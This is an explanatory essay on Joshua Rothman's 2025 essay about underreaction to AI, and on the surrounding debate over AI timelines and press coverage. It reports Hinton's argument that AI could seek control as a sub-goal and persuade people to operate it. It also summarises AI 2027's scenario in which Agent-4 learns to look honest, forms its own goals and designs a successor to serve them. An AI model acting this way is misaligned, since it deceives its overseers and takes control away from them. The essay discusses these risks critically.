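# Joshua Rothman's "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?"

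## The essay and Rothman's case in April 2025

"Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" is an essay by the American journalist Joshua Rothman, published in his *New Yorker* column, Open Questions, on 1 April 2025. Rothman asks whether people outside the artificial intelligence (AI) industry are responding adequately to how quickly the technology is improving. The failure he has in mind can be called underreaction, meaning a response by the public, the press or institutions that is too small or too late for the evidence available at the time.

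The week the essay came out, Rothman discussed it with David Remnick, the editor of *The New Yorker*, in *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, an episode of WNYC Studios' *The New Yorker Radio Hour*. Other writers have since quoted the essay, mostly to argue with it. This account relies on that interview and those commentaries rather than on the essay itself.

Three terms recur throughout the debate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of improvement.

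### Rothman, the column and Geoffrey Hinton

Rothman came to AI from literature. He was finishing a doctorate in English in 2008 when the financial crisis halted university hiring, and he went into journalism instead, as he told Chip Scanlan in an interview for Nieman Storyboard, a site about narrative journalism. He joined *The New Yorker* in 2012 and edited its pieces about ideas. The GoldLab Foundation's biography, *Joshua Rothman*, lists him as a staff writer and describes Open Questions as a weekly column about intellectual life.

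The method of Rothman's column explains much of how he approaches AI. In a December 2024 conversation, which Sophie Poole published in 2025 as *Joshua Rothman*, he said that he writes roughly 2,000 words a week and often starts from an ordinary part of life that seems to raise a larger question. A column about packing a bag, for example, became one about predicting the future. He also admitted that always writing "we think this" and "we do that" is a weakness of the style, and that readers have reasons to object. The title of the AI essay also uses "we", and it matters whom that includes.

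Rothman also came to the subject through Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist often called the godfather of AI. Hinton spent decades on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simulated neurons, when most researchers expected little from them. He left Google in 2023 and began warning publicly about the technology. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics (Wright, 2026, *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*). Rothman spent four nights on Hinton's island in Ontario and published a 10,000-word profile of him on 13 November 2023.

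Hinton set out the warning most fully in a recorded talk with Rothman, released that month as *Geoffrey Hinton*, also from WNYC Studios. He first explained that ten thousand copies of one neural network can each learn from different data, then combine what they have learned by sharing the changes to make to their connection strengths. People cannot do this because every brain is wired differently. Hinton concluded that such systems might already be as good as people and could become much smarter.

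The danger comes from goals. An effective system has to be able to set sub-goals for itself, much as a traveller who wants to get home needs to reach an airport. Getting more control is a sub-goal that helps with almost everything, so a system could come to seek control even though nobody told it to or built a desire for power into it. Hinton thought that cutting the system off from physical equipment would not help, since a much more intelligent system could talk people into operating it. He said that nobody knew how to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI to do useful things without ever wanting to take over. He separately worried about bad actors, and gave the example of Vladimir Putin ordering an autonomous weapon to kill Ukrainians.

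Not all of Hinton's colleagues accept this. Yann LeCun, a former student of his who then ran AI research at Meta, told Rothman for the profile that he was not scared, and that a desire to dominate "has nothing to do with intelligence". Rothman answered with the example of spiders and ants. The spiders at the cottage did not want to dominate anything, yet their webs had covered the windows. This answers LeCun's point about motive well enough, but it does little to show that AI systems will spread in this way. Rothman accepted that either Hinton or LeCun could be right.

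When Rothman asked what people should do, Hinton said he had no advice. Rothman himself was fairly hopeful about AI in 2023. He told Remnick that if people could build it, they could hopefully control it in some way, and said, "I think it's worth it." By April 2025 he was telling Remnick that he was "pretty freaked out about it". This is a smaller change than it seems, because he had also said in 2023 that Hinton's view freaked him out. The bigger change was that he now had something to recommend.

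### The property analysis

In the essay, Rothman has an AI system analyse a property. jsr6720's *AI use amongst non-technology people*, a short note on a personal website, reproduces his assessment. Rothman thought a real-estate lawyer might have done better, "but not in three minutes, or for two hundred bucks". The system made a few errors, such as overestimating the size of the property, but corrected that one quickly and thoroughly when he pointed it out.

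The commentator objects that a system like ChatGPT will produce whatever the user guides it towards, and that relying on one to decide whether to sell a home "feels foolish". The commentator argues that the comparison should be based on expertise rather than speed and price.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Rothman had granted that the lawyer might do better work, and his point was about what a person can now get in three minutes. One can find that remarkable and still think it unwise to rely on it when selling a house. I think the detail about the size of the property is a stronger objection to Rothman's example than the commentator's complaint is.

 

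Rothman caught the mistake because he already knew roughly how big the place was. He might not have noticed a mistake about zoning or tax, and then the system's tendency to correct itself would not have helped.

Rothman had noticed something related in 2023. He told Remnick that people who try a chatbot for the first time see its mistakes, and become impressed only after using it for longer. He compared it to having a small child, whose parent notices every advance while a visiting friend just sees a little child. If he was right, many people who dismissed AI in 2025 were judging it after too little use. But the comparison could also mean that regular users overrate chatbots, as parents can overrate their children.

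*Large Language Muddle*, which Truthdig republished from the literary magazine *n+1* later in 2025, makes more or less that charge. It groups Rothman's essay with more than a dozen *New Yorker* pieces from that spring and summer in which a writer tries a chatbot, is shaken by how well it does, and ends up resigned to it. The polemic quotes Rothman describing "both an 'Aha!' and an 'uh-oh' moment" after ChatGPT completed an onerous personal-finance task, possibly the property analysis, and likens his tone to that of a science-fiction hero watching the aliens land. Despite the mockery, the criticism is fair in that one good result on one person's paperwork is weak evidence for an epochal change. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that ordinary people had begun to hand consequential work to these systems, which is itself a reason to pay attention.

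### What Rothman told Remnick

On the radio, Rothman spent little time on what AI could do for him and much more on who would be in charge of it. He began with weapons, arguing that if AI makes countries far better at building technical things, we should expect the country with the best AI to have the best robot army. Remnick said this was already visible in Ukraine, and Rothman agreed, adding that the US government has a research programme on automated fighter planes.

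His next worry was automated government, in which an AI might decide how long a convicted person's sentence should be, or whether someone qualifies for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. As he put it, people would have less of a say in how things go, and computers would have more. Even if officials could overrule the AI, they might not, for a reason Rothman had given in 2023. A doctor who thinks an AI diagnosis is probably wrong has to go on the record against a system that looks objective and powerful, and many might keep quiet. A judge or a benefits officer would be in much the same position.

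Remnick asked why, in that case, Rothman seemed so calm. Rothman said he wasn't, and that he kept more than one picture of the future in mind.

In the fast scenario, Rothman said, "we live in a science fiction novel". The technology arrives next year or the year after, and people have little chance to intervene. Remnick asked whether this was simply because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said so. Rothman answered that AI would learn to make itself better, a process called recursive self-improvement. He called this the scenario that worries Hinton, "and it's real". He wished a functional government would step in, but he did not think there was one.

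Attributing the self-improvement argument to Hinton needs some care, because in the 2023 profile and broadcast he had dwelt on different ideas, namely copying and control as a sub-goal. Self-improvement concerns how fast AI advances, while the argument about control concerns what a capable system would do. AI could improve itself very quickly and stay obedient, or improve slowly and still seek control. Rothman's fast scenario is mostly about how much time people will have.

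In the slow scenario, the technology "just takes a while", and people can weigh in. They might agree that certain boundaries should not be crossed, or pass a law to enforce them. Rothman noted that laws already protect children online, and that another could stop computers that pretend to be adults from preying on them. He hoped that within a few years people would start to take the need to think ahead seriously, which he said they had never done before. Two forecasts from the same month, "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", described fast and slow futures in far more detail.

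Phones were Rothman's example of what happens when nobody thinks ahead. He used them to illustrate a loss of control, since an algorithm chooses what people see and leans towards whatever is provocative, contentious or alarming. He also used them as a historical precedent, in which society mostly let a technology work its way into daily life and replace old habits with new ones. Remnick added, "We did nothing."

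Earlier in the programme, the journalist Stephen Witt had said that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks Hinton is being ridiculous and considers arguing against AI as pointless as arguing against electricity. Remnick asked Rothman whether the job of moral philosopher had to fall to people like Huang. Rothman said that in practice it already had, and he put some of the blame on himself. He said that as a humanist working in media, he needed to think harder about what AI should and should not do in his own world, and to talk about it.

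Rothman used schools as his example. He said many people in AI regard schools as a century-old institution that could just go away, which he found a very narrow view of what schools do and how children live. He did not want screens to replace teachers, and he thought parents and teachers had to say so. He acknowledged that this could sound naive against a "big technological juggernaut", but argued that nobody had tried it yet.

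### How far speaking up can reach

Rothman did not tell Remnick which scenario he thought more likely. But by his own description, the fast scenario leaves the public almost no room to act, and he does not believe there is a government that might act in the public's place. His call to speak up therefore rests mainly on the slow scenario, even though much of the alarm comes from the fast one.

This gap can be filled by arguing that nobody knows how fast A.I. will advance, and that public discussion takes little effort and will help if there turns out to be time. Rothman came close to making this argument. It works as long as discussion does not displace whatever would help if progress is fast, such as technical research on alignment or emergency powers for governments. The phone analogy gives him a stronger reason for urgency, because habits and business models form early and are harder to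 change later, whether or not machines improve themselves.

Hinton's outlook fits less easily with Rothman's case. In 2023 Rothman had reported, with some sympathy, that Hinton did not expect "people sitting around and talking" to work these problems out, and thought the answers would have to come from developing the technology. Two years later Rothman was asking for more talk. The two positions are compatible if they are about different problems. Parents cannot settle by discussion whether a superintelligence will seek control, but they can settle whether a school should replace its teachers, and legislators can decide whether software may set a prison sentence. Most of what Rothman wanted people to speak up about was of this second kind, so his advice is more practical than Hinton's but does little to address Hinton's main fear.

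Weapons are a harder problem still, even with plenty of time. Hinton told Rothman that competition between nations would keep any one of them from stopping, and he declined to sign a 2023 petition for a six-month pause in AI research because China would not pause. The extra years to negotiate in a slow scenario would not give countries a reason to trust each other. Rothman had recognized this difficulty himself in 2023, when he said that one impulse is to say that we can control this, and another is to ask "What do we mean by we?"

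Remnick objected more bluntly that people haven't tried because they feel helpless in the face of such complex technology and have no political agency over it. Rothman replied "Absolutely", but disagreed in part. His own school district was discussing a ban on cell phones, and though it dismayed him that this was happening only in 2025, he took it as a sign that people were not totally powerless. After saying "maybe" three times, he suggested that people who had touched "the hot stove of the phone" might think twice before walking into "the furnace of AI".

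The phone ban answers part of what Remnick said by showing that a local body can limit how a technology is used in its own buildings, even belatedly. But the ban was still only under discussion, and it does not show that anyone outside the industry can influence what companies build. Rothman's remarks about schools are a better reply to the point about complexity, because a parent can know what a school is for without understanding neural networks.

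*Large Language Muddle* offers a stronger example than Rothman's. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from replacing them with AI or requiring them to use it. Though scornful, the Truthdig polemic is close to Rothman here: "We ought to stop acting like impotence in some realms means impotence everywhere." But it calls for outright refusal, while he wants a conversation, and it rests partly on the mistaken belief that AI's improvement was about to stall. It also concedes that film is far more unionised than the media or universities are ever likely to be. The screenwriters had a union and could strike, and the parents in Rothman's district had a school board.

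## Rival forecasts in 2025

In 2025, informed people's estimates of how long society had to prepare for advanced AI differed by decades. They disagreed partly because they defined AGI differently, but more because some expected the big changes to happen when a company built a powerful system, while others expected them only once everyone else had learned to use it.

### What the insiders expected

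Starting in 2020, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded more than a hundred conversations, increasingly with people who build AI. He and Gavin Leech arranged excerpts by theme in *The Scaling Era*, which Stripe Press published in October 2025. The interviewees include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

Scaling means making AI models more capable by using more computing power, more data and larger models. Researchers found by experiment that models improve predictably as these inputs grow. According to *Between Hype and History*, a 2026 American Affairs review of the book, this suggests that better AI may depend less on breakthroughs than on putting more resources into existing methods. But when asked why the pattern holds, Amodei answered "we still don't know", so nobody can work out from theory where it would end.

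The book's last chapter collects the interviewees' dates for AGI, which run from 2025 to 2040, though some declined to give one. The dates are hard to compare because each interviewee defines AGI differently, as Arena Magazine's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence* notes, citing a footnote in the book.

The *American Affairs* reviewer takes the spread as a sign of sincerity, because hype would probably have produced more uniform answers. That may be right, but the reviewer also notes that leading sceptics are missing. The book has nothing from Yann LeCun, who considers large language models (the kind behind ChatGPT) a dead end, or from Gary Marcus, who has long argued that scaling will hit fundamental limits. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of machine reasoning, supplies most of the dissent. The reviewer calls the result "a community talking to itself". So 2040 is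 only the latest date that Patel's guests gave, and many informed people outside that circle expected a longer wait.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a much more detailed forecast, appeared on 3 April 2025, two days after Rothman's essay. It describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had quit OpenAI in protest the year before.

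OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research. It starts with coding, partly because a computer can check whether code works, which makes the skill easier to train. Each model then helps build the next.

| Date in the scenario | System | What it can do | Pace of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems, but needs close management | 1.5 times |
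| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms human coders, quickly and cheaply | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | About 50 times |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Far exceeds the best human researchers | No figure |

In their forecast for March 2027, the authors did allow for limits on how much faster coding speeds up research. OpenBrain then has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at thirty times human speed, yet the pace of algorithmic progress, which means finding better methods rather than buying more computing power, only quadruples. Coding is just one part of research, and more of it brings diminishing returns. The pace of overall progress only about doubles, because the authors credit roughly half of past progress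 to increases in computing power.

The main jump comes between March and September. With coding automated, OpenBrain can mass-produce exercises that teach its models "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The forecast therefore depends heavily on research taste, which "AI 2027" concedes is hard to train because feedback is slow and data is scarce. If AI stayed mediocre at choosing experiments, OpenBrain might remain closer to the fourfold speedup.

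In the scenario, OpenBrain also begins to lose control of its AI, Agent-4. Training rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, rewards answers that look honest whether or not they are. Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own and tries to design a successor that will serve them. Researchers find signs of this, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo. The evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. The scenario also has a more hopeful ending.

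The public first hears of Agent-4 from that leak, which may be the most important detail for Rothman's question. OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, so everyone else judges AI by weaker products. In this scenario, people could underreact even if they paid close attention to every AI product they could buy.

### Why adoption takes time

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" on 15 April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also named AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to shape them.

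Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's route from laboratory to society into four stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each of the first three. Large language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who use AI to create simple apps are early adopters. The fourth stage is adaptation, when organisations and laws change to fit the technology.

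Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Invention may slow down because researchers need new ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the AI field is unusually bad at finding them. Turning a model into a product takes time because it has to be reliable as well as capable. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, discusses self-driving cars, which have to encounter failures on real roads to learn from them. The consequences of mistakes also matter, since a shopping agent's mistakes cost money, while a bad paragraph in an AI-written research report is easy to delete.

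Early adoption depends on people's habits. OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Adaptation is even harder because many people have to agree on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

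People who expect fast adoption often cite ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months of launch. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, includes the figure as part of their case. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it measures curiosity. A year later the number had apparently only doubled, and a count of users doesn't show how many have changed the way they work. This objection seems right, though it doesn't address the rest of the case for fast adoption.

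A better argument in the same review is that sufficiently capable AI could overcome the barriers itself by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. History can't settle this, because earlier technologies such as the electric motor couldn't redesign the factories that used them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the technology, in areas such as liability and regulation, and should stay there. Their answer is partly a hope about how institutions will behave, and they describe their thesis as a prescription as well as a prediction.

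Cotra also objected that full automation has to wait for the most cautious hospital or law firm, but a single reckless or criminal user, whom regulation slows much less, could cause the first disaster. Narayanan agreed that the world is badly prepared for pandemics, with or without AI, and wanted governments to spend heavily on defences. Cotra then asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox. He said some version of a pause might be justified if the evidence was strong and the pause would keep the ability from attackers. Slow adoption may therefore give schools and employers decades to adapt, but leave much less time to prepare for bioterrorism.

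### What would count as evidence

Narayanan told Cotra that it would count against his view if AI trained on games and simulations became good at messy real-world tasks. A truly reliable shopping agent would be "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change his views substantially if AI companies let their own systems lead teams and move significant sums of money.

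High test scores, however, would not change his mind much. He and Kapoor think that a model can beat experts on a standard test and still be unable to do their jobs. They wrote that even a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, because the thesis is about how slowly effects follow from capabilities. This makes it hard to refute with news from AI laboratories. But they acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, and they made a few narrower predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

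*AI 2027* predicted that AI would be speeding up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026 and would surpass human coders in March 2027. If AI became excellent at coding but research sped up only a little, that would count against the forecast's central mechanism, whatever happened in the wider economy.

Kapoor and Narayanan joined three of the *AI 2027* authors to state both camps' tests in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk on 12 November 2025. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. All five also expected AI to beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so those scores cannot show which camp is right.

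### Rothman's "Two Paths for A.I."

Rothman compared the two forecasts in a follow-up essay, "Two Paths for A.I.", published by 28 May 2025, when RealClearBooks linked to it (*Two Paths for A.I*, 2025). The essay opens with Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI. In it, Rothman recalls a phone call in which he found Kokotajlo "affable, informed, and anxious". Kokotajlo told him that work on alignment was falling behind gains in intelligence, and that researchers were rushing to create systems they could not control. Rothman had presented his fast scenario on the radio in April mainly as a lack of time to intervene, and Kokotajlo's warning adds a reason why that time would matter.

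Rothman's advice to speak up fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast better than it fits *AI 2027*. In their forecast, institutions such as schools and courts make many of the choices, while in *AI 2027* one company and a small committee make the decisive ones.

Rothman told Remnick that he kept more than one picture of the future in mind, which is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. They warn that a mixture of the two worldviews can easily contradict itself, since each has its own account of how technology changes society. But someone can be unsure which account is true without blending the two. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale, which is a good reason to prepare for both futures.

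### GPT-5 and the supposed stall

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, disappointing many people who had expected a leap. That month Cal Newport, filling in for Rothman at *The New Yorker*, argued that progress might have stalled. He found critics such as Marcus "increasingly moderate" and asked readers to consider a near future in which AI "might not get much better than this" (quoted in onfocus, *The New Yorker*, 2025).

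GPT-5 brought a surge of interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but they found it strange that one product could change people's minds about the whole direction of AI. Their case for slow change had never depended on capabilities stalling. They also thought that critics had misjudged GPT-5, whose main improvement was in usability. It chose automatically between faster models and "thinking" ones, which led many more people to use the latter.

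Any stall was brief. *American Affairs* cites Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, all from late 2025, as impressive models that were evidence against it. The reviewer also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which estimates how long a task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a person. That length had been doubling about every seven months. A 50% success rate is far below what most employers would accept, but the measure is useful for checking whether progress had stopped, and it had not. The advances of 2026 weakened Newport's argument further.

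Newport had also presented the critics' view that AI is important but unlikely to transform daily life drastically. Better models alone do not refute this view, because it is partly about adoption. The reaction to GPT-5 confused adoption with technical progress, and people who doubted that AI would quickly change the economy could wrongly conclude that the technology had stopped improving.

### How the forecasters moved their dates

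When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors' median dates for strong AGI were already later than 2027. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. According to the joint *Asterisk* essay, Kokotajlo's median was then 2028, and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both said 2031. By November, Kokotajlo had moved to 2030, Larsen to 2033 and Lifland to 2035.

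The group revised its forecast again that winter. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than the scenario.

These changes amount to a few years, while the two sides disagree by decades. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* team had expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. The later dates mostly fit that range and would still give a city that plans schools or power stations very little time.

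By the group's own estimate, reported in the AI newsletter Second Thoughts, AI was progressing about 65% as fast as predicted. The most important part of the forecast did worse: the boost that AI was giving to its own development was only 17% of the predicted level. This is good evidence against the group's timing but weaker evidence against the mechanism, because the scenario puts most of the acceleration near the end, after AI has taken over research judgement.

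In November the two camps still agreed on a good deal. In their joint essay, all five writers thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would look much the same at the start of that year. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, a prediction that its mathematical results in 2026 made much harder to believe. They agreed that companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and that current AI should not control government decisions, one of the uses that had worried Rothman.

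In 2026, Kokotajlo's team published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the scenario describes what the team thinks should happen, rather than what it forecasts. In it, the United States and China agree to hold AI back while researchers solve alignment.

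## Writers argue over whether the press dismisses AI, 2025 to early 2026

As forecasters debated how fast AI would advance, essayists and editors disagreed about whether their own profession was ignoring it. They tended to treat three questions as one: what AI can do, whether it is good, and how much attention it deserves. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, a critic may loathe AI because it is so capable, and an editor who thinks it overrated may still cover it every day.

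### Mounk's charge

Yascha Mounk, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, made the bluntest accusation in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, an undated essay that he seems to have published in the summer of 2025. He thought the arrival of AI was at least as important as the Industrial Revolution. He complained that prestigious outlets treated it as one topic among many, like an observer in early nineteenth-century Manchester who studied molehills and missed a mountain.

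Mounk's main example was Jia Tolentino's *New Yorker* essay "My Brain Finally Broke", from early May 2025. Tolentino called AI "frankly gross" and wrote that she had never used ChatGPT. Mounk compared her to a priest who denounces railways and boasts that he has never ridden on one.

This criticism fits the sentence better than it fits Tolentino's essay as a whole. She was badly placed to judge ChatGPT's abilities, but she had clearly noticed how AI was affecting other people. Longreads (2025), in *my brain finally broke*, recommended the essay as a piece about the struggle to make sense of reality, and quoted a passage about fake images of real people and chatbots that stand between patients and the humans who could settle a medical bill.

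Mounk divided "AI denialism" into three claims: that AI is incompetent, that it is only a "stochastic parrot", and that its economic effects are overstated. The parrot phrase, from a 2021 paper, describes a system that strings together words that usually occur together, without understanding them. Mounk granted that chatbots invent quotations when he asks them to find one he half remembers. But he thought they rivalled all but the most gifted people in most fields, and that their ability to do work in seconds would change the world regardless of how they did it.

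He argued that a technology useful to every industry spreads slowly because firms have to reorganise around it. He wrote that medicine had changed little because it is strictly regulated and doctors have every incentive to avoid being replaced. He also doubted that new jobs would replace the old ones, as they had after earlier inventions, because no earlier invention could do most tasks better than most people. He expected economists who relied on that pattern to repeat the mistake of Thomas Malthus, whose theory of population fitted the past and then failed.

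Mounk's point about reorganisation resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption. It also makes "denialist" an odd word for an economist who observes, as Mounk did, that the productivity gains have not arrived. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) objected to the word when an AI executive used it in another article, arguing that it lets people dismiss critics without answering them. Mounk did answer the critics, so the complaint applies more to his label than to his essay.

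He also admitted that most articles in his own magazine, *Persuasion*, did not touch on AI, and that those that did often had surprisingly few readers. This suggests a more ordinary explanation than denial. Editors may believe that AI matters but lack writers who understand it or an audience that wants to read about it.

### deBoer's reply

The essayist Freddie deBoer answered Mounk in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, also in 2025. He thought the press was too credulous about AI and that believers in an AI revolution had already "won the news cycle". He complained that the *New York Times* had devoted an issue of its magazine to AI without a line of real scepticism, and he mocked the steady supply of articles asking whether AI was underhyped, though he did not name Rothman's.

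Neither writer counted articles. The *n+1* editors came closest by tallying *New Yorker* essays from that spring and summer. Based on that tally, Mounk was probably wrong about the quantity of coverage, at least in *The New Yorker*, which supplied his main example, though he could still have been right about its quality.

deBoer traced the belief in imminent transformation to an emotional need. Many people are dissatisfied with modern life and no longer expect gradual improvement. Consciousness also puts each person at the centre of events, which makes it hard not to think one's own time special. He concluded that people like Mounk were really asking for release from pointless meetings and student loans, and ultimately from ageing and death. He compared them to earlier believers in a great rupture, including the Xhosa people in southern Africa who slaughtered their cattle because a girl prophesied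 that this would bring rebirth, and then starved.

A need to believe something does not make it false, and the same kind of explanation can be used against sceptics, as Mounk did when he dismissed scepticism as "cope". But such a need is a good reason to look harder at the evidence, and deBoer had a telling example. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had published a long, careful article on embryo screening. Near the end, he wondered in passing whether people would still be growing old and getting diabetes in 2070. deBoer noticed that Alexander gave this enormous claim almost none of the scrutiny he gave everything else.

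DeBoer's best point about what AI could do was that a system that occasionally invents facts without warning needs constant checking, which cancels much of the benefit of delegating work to it. In ten minutes he got ChatGPT to confirm his false memory about contestants on an old television show. Rothman's property analysis raised the same problem, since he caught the mistake only because he knew the answer. But deBoer also insisted that language models cannot reason at all, a claim that is very hard to defend given AI's mathematical results in 2026.

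### Whether the past is a guide

DeBoer's reply relied on base rates, meaning how often something has happened before. He said "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make" is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. He cited the Human Genome Project, which clever people had expected to transform medicine, as a recent example of a revolution that didn't happen.

In 2024, deBoer had put numbers on the argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. If humanity lasts 300,000 years and a person lives for 100, that life covers about 0.03% of human history (he mistakenly wrote 0.33%). He argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within that lifetime, and he asked for extraordinary evidence from anyone who thought it did.

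Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* on 10 September 2024 that the right calculation depends on the kind of event. DeBoer's method works for asteroids, which strike at random over time, but not for the greatest playwright in history, who could be anyone who has ever lived. About 7% of those people are alive now. Alexander expected major inventions to follow technological and economic growth, much of which is recent.

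World GDP has tripled since deBoer was born, from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion. Alexander estimated that this was about 20% of all the growth in history, measured on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. A similar calculation using productivity gave 15%, despite the slowdown since the mid-twentieth century that deBoer had emphasised. Alexander therefore estimated a 15% chance, roughly, that the greatest advance so far would fall within deBoer's lifetime. Since there have been two changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he doubled this to get a roughly 30% chance of another in a lifetime.

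The 30% estimate is rough because it depends on two past events and on a debatable way of measuring progress. But even a third of it would be hundreds of times deBoer's figure. Alexander's more important point was that observation should override any such starting estimate. For example, a baby has about a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but one who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that estimate.

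deBoer's principle has a further weakness, which is that it would have given the same answer in Manchester in 1800. He himself regards the period from about 1830 to 1970 as extraordinary, with its electricity, sanitation and flight, and a sceptic who applied his rule at the start of it would have missed all of them. The rule cannot distinguish a real break from a false one, since it uses no information about the technology in question. Mounk's comparison with the Industrial Revolution has a similar defect, because he picked a precedent that worked out. Even the genome project is an awkward example for deBoer. Embryo screening depends on reading DNA, and he conceded that it "might prove to be a big deal".

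The *Scaling Era* review in American Affairs makes the case against base rates more generously. The reviewer writes that policymakers who ignore grand announcements are usually right, as are people who bet against start-ups, about 90% of which fail. But this habit fails for rare events with enormous consequences. The reviewer says that in a real breakthrough, talented people would devote careers to the technology, investors would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and its own builders would be surprised. Bubbles also attract talent and money, so those signs prove little. Surprise at measured progress is more informative, as is the reviewer's question about how many more years of scaling it would take to change a sceptic's mind.

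### "Show me!"

deBoer did say what would change his mind. Within 25 years of cars reaching ordinary buyers, he wrote, anyone could see the difference by walking outside, whereas films shot in 2015 and 2025 seem to show the same world. He wanted AI's believers to point to changes of that size instead of predicting them: "Show me!"

That is a reasonable demand to make of anyone who says the revolution has already happened. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to prepare, because by the time a change is visible, people have already made many of the choices that shape it. Rothman made this kind of complaint about phones.

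In February 2026 deBoer turned the demand into a wager, offering to bet Alexander $5,000 that the economy would stay "normal" for three years, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer as saying he chose economic measures because vague terms such as AGI let people move the goalposts.

deBoer defined normal broadly. *zeshen's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces some of the bet's terms. US unemployment could rise as high as 18%, above its 2020 pandemic peak, and GDP could fall by 30% or grow by 35%, and the economy would still count as normal. zeshen would have taken deBoer's side on every listed term except the condition that no occupational category lose half its jobs. deBoer could easily win such a bet even if AI transformed science or warfare, or put millions out of work.

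In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US GDP per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Their opponents, including the economist Benjamin Moll, staked $240,000. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above 20%, so someone could join MacAskill's side while thinking it would probably lose.

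### The case for refusal

The *n+1* editors' "Large Language Muddle", published on 10 September 2025 and republished by Truthdig, was mainly about whether AI is good. The editors also mocked Rothman and his colleagues and objected to how such writers defend humanity. They asked, "Are our worst qualities the best we can do?", because the essayists settle on doubt, failure and imperfection as the things machines cannot match.

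They wanted an attack on the technology instead. They argued that companies had built it from other people's writing without paying for it, that data centres wasted water and energy, and that intellectuals who resign themselves to AI end up helping to sell it. They asked editors to refuse machine-written work and teachers to return to handwritten exams and one-to-one tutoring. They also wanted to make using AI shameful: "Put plainly, you should feel bad for using AI."

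The editorial is less consistent about what AI can do. It describes machine prose as threadbare and mechanical, yet warns that distinguishing it from human work will become "measurably harder" until the systems stop improving. The complaints about ownership and waste do not depend on the prose being bad, and they would become more urgent if it were good.

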